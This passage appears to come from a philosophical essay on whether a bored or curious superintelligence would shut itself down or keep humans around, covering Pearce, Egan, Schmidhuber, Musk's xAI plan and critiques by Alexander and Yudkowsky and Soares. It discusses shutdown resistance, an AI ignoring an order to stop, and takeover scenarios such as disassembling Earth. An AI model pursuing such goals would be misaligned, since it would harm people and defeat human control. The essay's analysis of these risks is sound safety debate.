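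This argument uses uncertainty better than the unpredictability reply does, because Bostrom's machine needs neither a challenge nor any interest in one. Counting the same cubes for the ten-thousandth time is easy, teaches the machine almost nothing and would bore any human. The machine continues because a tiny doubt remains and nothing else it could do is worth more. It would not withdraw even if the exhaustion premise were true of it.

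### Editing boredom away

The checking machine cannot be bored. A machine that can be bored could also avoid withdrawing by changing whatever makes it bored.

The British philosopher David Pearce proposed something similar for people. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, his 1995 online manifesto, he argued that humans should use biotechnology to abolish suffering, and he expected this to end boredom too. Differences between degrees of well-being would guide people's choices, as pain does now, because people who were always equally blissful would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Someone who had read the same book too often would find it merely pleasant and pick up another that was wonderful. In the terms used here, Pearce would remove felt boredom but keep functional boredom.

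A machine built this way would switch tasks without ever disliking one. If every task became equally dull, it would lose the incentive to switch, but it would have no discomfort to escape. This weakens the premise that a bored superintelligence would withdraw, because a machine that still mildly enjoys making cubes after a hundred years has no reason to stop.

Peer, the maker of table legs in Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), gives himself new passions, so he does not depend on finding anything that would have interested him before. In *Attempting Immortality*, Farnell (2000) reads this as a failure, because Peer's "prosthetic interests" only fill a void and in an infinite life he must eventually find that he has done everything already. Farnell points to another character, Durham, who has lived twenty-five lives as a series of software copies and decides that he wants a single life, even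 if it has to end. Durham finally replaces himself with a new person who merely inherits his memories.

Durham's weariness doesn't show that Peer must grow weary too, because coming full circle is a problem only for someone who notices it and minds, and Peer can alter both his memory and what he minds. Farnell's point about identity is stronger. Peer becomes a long series of people linked only by a little memory, and he stops pretending that there is one real person behind the changes. The first Peer may have ended as surely as Durham did, even though later versions of him still make table legs.

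Peer's case supports most of the boredom argument. He can be bored, so he satisfies the capacity premise. He programs new interests because his old ones would not last, which is close to admitting exhaustion. He departs from the argument only at the last step, by changing his desires instead of withdrawing, but that is enough to defeat it as stated, since its conclusion needs all three premises. A defender could reply that the original machine did lose interest and that something else took over its hardware. But that would not reassure people who hope a dangerous superintelligence will get bored and stop. They would still be living with an active superintelligence, and they would know less about what it wanted.

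Peer and Menezes's puzzle program both rewrite what they want. Peer chooses a desire to make table legs, which he can satisfy only by working, while the program chooses a desire that needs no work and then does nothing. If Peer cared only about being satisfied, he could have made himself fascinated by an empty room, so he must also want to be doing something. Whether a bored superintelligence would choose to work or do nothing depends on whether it wanted activity or only wanted its boredom to end.

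### Switching off needs a reason

Shutting down is an action, and an agent takes an action only if something in its goals or programming favours it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied when an idealised agent that maximises reward would choose to end its existence. They define death as the point after which the agent no longer observes or does anything. A dead agent collects no more reward, so death is worth zero. They proved that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seek it if they are always negative.

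This result lets us work out exactly how bad boredom would have to be for a machine to switch itself off. Imagine a machine that earns between 0 and 1 point a day, depending on how interested it is, and nothing while it is off. It will stay on as long as anything still earns it a hundredth of a point. Now subtract one point from every day it is on, so that its dullest day is worth −1 and its most interesting day is worth 0. Being off is still worth 0, so the machine will switch itself off at the first opportunity, even if today would have been 99 per cent as interesting as a day can be.

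Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually doesn't change what an agent does, because it lowers all the options equally. If the agent can also shut down, the subtraction lowers every option except shutting down. Boredom therefore gives a machine a motive to shut down only if its designers or its training set the value of boredom below the value of being off, which is not the case when boredom is just the absence of reward.

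Once an ideal knowledge-seeking agent has nothing left to learn, every available action is worth zero to it. Martin and colleagues set aside cases where every action is worth zero, since the agent then has no interesting decision to make. What the agent does in such a case depends on how its programmers told it to break ties. It would stop acting only if someone had made inactivity the default. If it picks at random, it may go on doing pointless things for as long as it has power.

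Even a machine that suffers from boredom has better options than permanent shutdown. Suppose each day of boredom subtracts one point and the machine expects a new problem worth 3,000 points in 1,000 days. Staying awake is then worth 2,000 points, suspending itself until the problem arrives is worth 3,000, and permanent shutdown is worth nothing. Removing the boredom might also be worth 3,000, without the need for suspension. Permanent shutdown makes sense only for a machine that expects nothing worthwhile, dislikes its condition, and cannot or will not change it.

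A superintelligence would also not necessarily fight to stay on. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it can't win games while unplugged. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that it takes substantial extra assumptions to conclude from this reasoning that AI systems in general would be very hard to shut down. One gap is that an agent can have several final goals, and staying on may help with one of them without helping with the whole set. For example, an assistant that wants to finish a report, but wants even more to do what its operator says, would leave the report unfinished if the operator told it to shut down.

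A machine is more likely to switch itself off because of its goals than because of boredom. If it had eradicated malaria, was sure enough of its success, and also wanted to avoid wasting electricity, it would have a good reason to shut down, even if it had enjoyed the work.

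## Whether humans would stay interesting to it

Some people argue that a curious superintelligence would protect humans because it would find them interesting. But if it lost interest in problems once it had solved them, it might also lose interest in people.

### Fascination followed by indifference

Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding machines for compressing what they observe, expects AIs to eventually lose interest in humans. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that AIs would be "super interested in us" as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. In the long run, they would be much more interested in other AIs and would emigrate to space, where there is far more sunlight. He repeated this forecast in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* and called the later stage a sort of "protection through lack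 of interest".

It follows fairly directly from Schmidhuber's theory that the machine would lose interest in people. If it is rewarded for finding shorter descriptions of them, it gets no more reward once it has found the shortest one it can. It is less clear that people would then be safe. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that humans are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them, and that the people to fear are those who want the same things as you. He also conceded that humans have wiped out many species by accident.

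Schmidhuber's best argument is that the machines would have little reason to want the Earth. The rest of the solar system gets about two billion times as much sunlight, so they would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. But they could harm it without landing on it, because enough solar collectors around the Sun would leave the Earth in the dark unless the machines left a gap. The gap would let through about a two-billionth of the Sun's output. A machine with even a slight interest in people might give that up, but without any such interest it would need another reason. Schmidhuber also expects AIs to spread until they fill the visible universe, which makes it harder to believe that they would all leave one planet alone.

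He was less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from about 2011. He wrote that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because many users will give AIs many different goals, often in conflict with human ones. He expected competition for resources to decide which goals spread. If he is right, machines curious about people will last only if their curiosity helps them compete, or at least doesn't hold them back.

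### Musk's case for a curious AI

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity" because a world with humans is much more interesting than one without them. He added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. His argument depends on the AI staying interested in humans.

Musk explained the idea at greater length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI with xAI's mission, to understand the universe, has to be curious and has to exist, so he expects it to want intelligence to spread and survive. It would also be curious about what becomes of humanity, which it can find out only if humanity continues. He said that "these things are only probabilities" and that it was better to try than not to.

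Patel replied that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three separate goals. He seems to be right that spreading humans is a separate goal, since someone can be curious about how a story ends without wanting it to go on forever. Mowshowitz, reviewing the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, called Musk's ideas about how to set an AI's goals "confused at best".

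Musk has also acknowledged that this plan would leave people with little power. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*, he thought it unlikely that humans would still be in charge in ten years. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that curiosity should lead an AI to see human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution. According to a summary in a Chinese version of that interview on Huxiu, he expected a superintelligence to treat humans as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them from a distance.

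Two of Musk's other remarks to Patel fit poorly with the plan. He suggested that Tesla should limit the intelligence of its self-driving cars in case they got bored, so he seems to accept the capacity premise. He also speculated that we might live in a simulation, and that whoever runs such simulations would switch off the boring ones. If a superintelligence treated humans the same way, people would be safe only until it got bored with them.

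### What else the machine could study

Musk's comparison of humans with Mars leaves out most of the alternatives. Patel accepted that humans are more interesting than rocks, but asked whether they are more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar objection in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He suggested that after a thousand years of studying humans, a curious AI might find intelligent lizard-people more appealing.

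In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an even less human alternative. They consider an AI whose only goal is to find simple explanations for what it observes, which is how they understand Schmidhuber's proposal. Such an AI could build devices that each produce complicated data from a simple starting number, or seed, and then reveal the seed. Yudkowsky put this objection to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009.

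Suppose a device turns a 100-bit seed into a million random-looking bits. Until the AI learns the seed, it has to store all million bits. After that, it can store just the seed and a short program, perhaps 1,100 bits in total. This saves almost a million bits, about a thousand times what it saved by noticing that a lamp went on and off every second. It can then build another device, or a billion of them, and none of this requires people.

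Schmidhuber could tighten the rule to reward only improvements in the machine's general method of description. Once the machine understood how the devices worked, it wouldn't need a better method to describe the next one, and the devices would become as dull as static. But the machine could make puzzles that did require a better method. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber described a system called PowerPlay, which repeatedly looks for the easiest problem it cannot yet solve and learns to solve it. A machine like that always has a problem at the right level of difficulty, and humans would have trouble competing with those problems for its interest.

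Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an experiment from the late 1970s to show how easily people imagine pleasant solutions that an optimiser has no reason to prefer. The biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some beetles laid fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became prone to eating larvae, but none shared their food or ate less of it. The experiment is a good warning against assuming that a machine would satisfy its curiosity in a way people like. But it is weak evidence about what a machine trained on human writing would want, since the beetles had learned nothing from people.

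Musk replied to Patel that a curious AI would want variety as well as quantity. Getting rid of humanity would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, while the AI would lose all the information associated with humans and never see how they might have developed.

A simple model shows why this is a serious reply. Suppose an AI controls a million planets and gains log₂(1 + n) points of knowledge from devoting n of them to one kind of thing. If it fills all of them with identical robots, it gains about 20 points. If it gives one of those planets to humans instead, it loses just over a millionth of a point from the robots and gains a whole point from the humans, so it should keep the humans.

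But an AI that follows this reasoning will not stop at two kinds. If it puts something different on each of a million planets, it gets a million data points. When some kinds teach more than others, humans keep their planet only if they are among the million most instructive things the AI can think of. Patel also raised this possibility, describing a million varieties of robot spread among the stars with humans still on Earth. Musk replied only that he didn't think humans would be in control.

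### Being hard to predict

Alexander's essay suggests that a superintelligence that judges how interesting things are by their complexity may find random noise more interesting than humans and replace them with it. Human unpredictability, which people sometimes hope will keep a superintelligence interested, might therefore not protect them.

That danger mainly affects machines that seek surprise. A machine that seeks learning progress would ignore the noise, but it would also ignore whatever is merely random in people. If a man tosses a coin every day to choose between soup and salad, each lunch gives the machine one bit of surprise, but after a few weeks it has almost nothing left to learn from his lunches. If his neighbour has soup only on days after her football team loses, her lunches are more interesting than his until the machine notices the pattern. After that, they are less surprising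 than his, and the machine has just as little left to learn from them.

People would hold such a machine's attention only if they kept producing new patterns it could learn. Humanity as a whole does this better than any one person's daily routine does. It invents languages, sports, religions and machines, and nobody in 1900 could have described the internet. This is the best argument for Musk's claim that a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops.

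People might produce new patterns too slowly to hold its attention. A machine that thought a million times as fast as a person could do a million years' worth of human thinking in one year. It might find each year's news interesting and still spend nearly all its time on something else. It might also see most of the news as minor variations on what it already knew, as many adults see teenage fashions.

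A superintelligent AI also wouldn't necessarily like the parts of us that we like. Alexander imagines an AI that finds fingerprint formation the most complex thing about humans, and their food culture a boring consequence of a few taste receptors. Such an AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everybody sludge.

### Interest without affection

Alexander's shortest objection is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and poke them. Each of these would satisfy its curiosity about humans and require it to keep some of them alive.

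Smallpox is an extreme example of something that people find interesting but do not value for its own sake. Doctors eradicated the disease, but two laboratories still keep frozen samples of the virus, partly for research. Scientific interest has helped save the virus from extinction without helping it flourish.

Much curiosity is also only a means to something else. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post about Musk's plan, observes that people most often want the truth because it helps them make useful predictions, and contrasts this with a child who loves dinosaurs. A machine that wanted titanium cubes would study humans if they might switch it off, but would lose interest once they no longer could.

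Musk drew a gentler comparison when Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without expanding the chimpanzees' territory. He answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set aside protected areas for them. But curiosity isn't the only reason people protect chimpanzees. Many think it would be wrong to let them die out, even if biologists had nothing left to learn from them. A reserve would also fall short of Musk's hope that AI will help humanity expand.

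A defender of Musk could answer Alexander that keeping people in tanks is a poor way to study them. A biologist who wants to know how wolves hunt has to watch wild ones, because captive wolves behave differently. Likewise, an AI that wanted to know what free societies do would need free societies to observe. It would also have to stay hidden, because people might behave differently if they knew a superintelligence was watching them.

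Alexander asks why the AI wouldn't dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then simulate the rest. A partial answer is that human history is chaotic, so small errors at the start of a simulation would soon make it diverge from what the real people would have done. The simulation could still show the AI many ways humanity might develop, but to find out what the real people would do next century, the AI would have to leave them alive and wait. It would do so only if it cared about that particular history. If it just wanted to understand how intelligent life develops, many simulated histories would probably teach it more than one real history.

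A superintelligence that studied humans out of curiosity might eventually stop. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then went back to crueller experiments once they knew. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, destroy the originals, run simulations until it had learned the general principles of intelligent life, and finally take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. This prediction is much more specific than anyone can reasonably be about a superintelligence, but a goal of curiosity alone doesn't rule it out. Schmidhuber also expects machines to be fascinated by humans only until they understand them, and his forecast differs mainly in what the machines do afterwards.

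An interesting outcome can also be terrible. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk would still want to be there to see AI turn out badly. Musk presumably doesn't want that outcome, but his wish to watch would do nothing to prevent it.

### Adding other values to curiosity

By December 2026, Musk was giving other reasons why an AI might look after people. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him telling Tablet magazine that he wanted to "imbue AI with those values" he regards as American, including freedom of action and thought. In Huxiu's translation, he suggests that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports that he also argued that humans are resilient and could serve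 as a safeguard if digital systems proved vulnerable. When the conversation turned to aliens, he allowed that humans might be "simply too primitive" to interest more advanced forms of life, Vedomosti reports. The same might be true of a superintelligence, which would be more advanced than humans at least in intelligence.

The safeguard argument shows that people would be useful to the AI, not that they would be interesting, and it would fail if the AI found a better backup. Caring about people's freedom would give the AI a more lasting reason not to put them in tanks, because that reason would still hold after it understood them. Many people still visit an elderly father after hearing his stories fifty times, because they love him.

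Giving a machine such a value would be difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. They point to xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after the company instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. They add that even an AI that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. The Grok episode shows how badly a company can misjudge the effect of an instruction, but it is much weaker evidence about what a future superintelligence would want.

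Alexander agrees that training is imprecise. An AI that passed every test of curiosity might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. It could achieve that by emptying the solar system, since no atoms would remain for it to be wrong about. He says this problem is no worse for Musk than for anyone else. He considers understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the entire plan for keeping people safe.

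He would rather build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be maximally curious, then tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people, whereas an AI built from the start to be curious might ignore the order to stop. Musk told Patel that it would be foolish to assume anyone could keep control of machines with a million times the intelligence of all living things. If Musk is right, an AI built to follow orders might ignore the order too.
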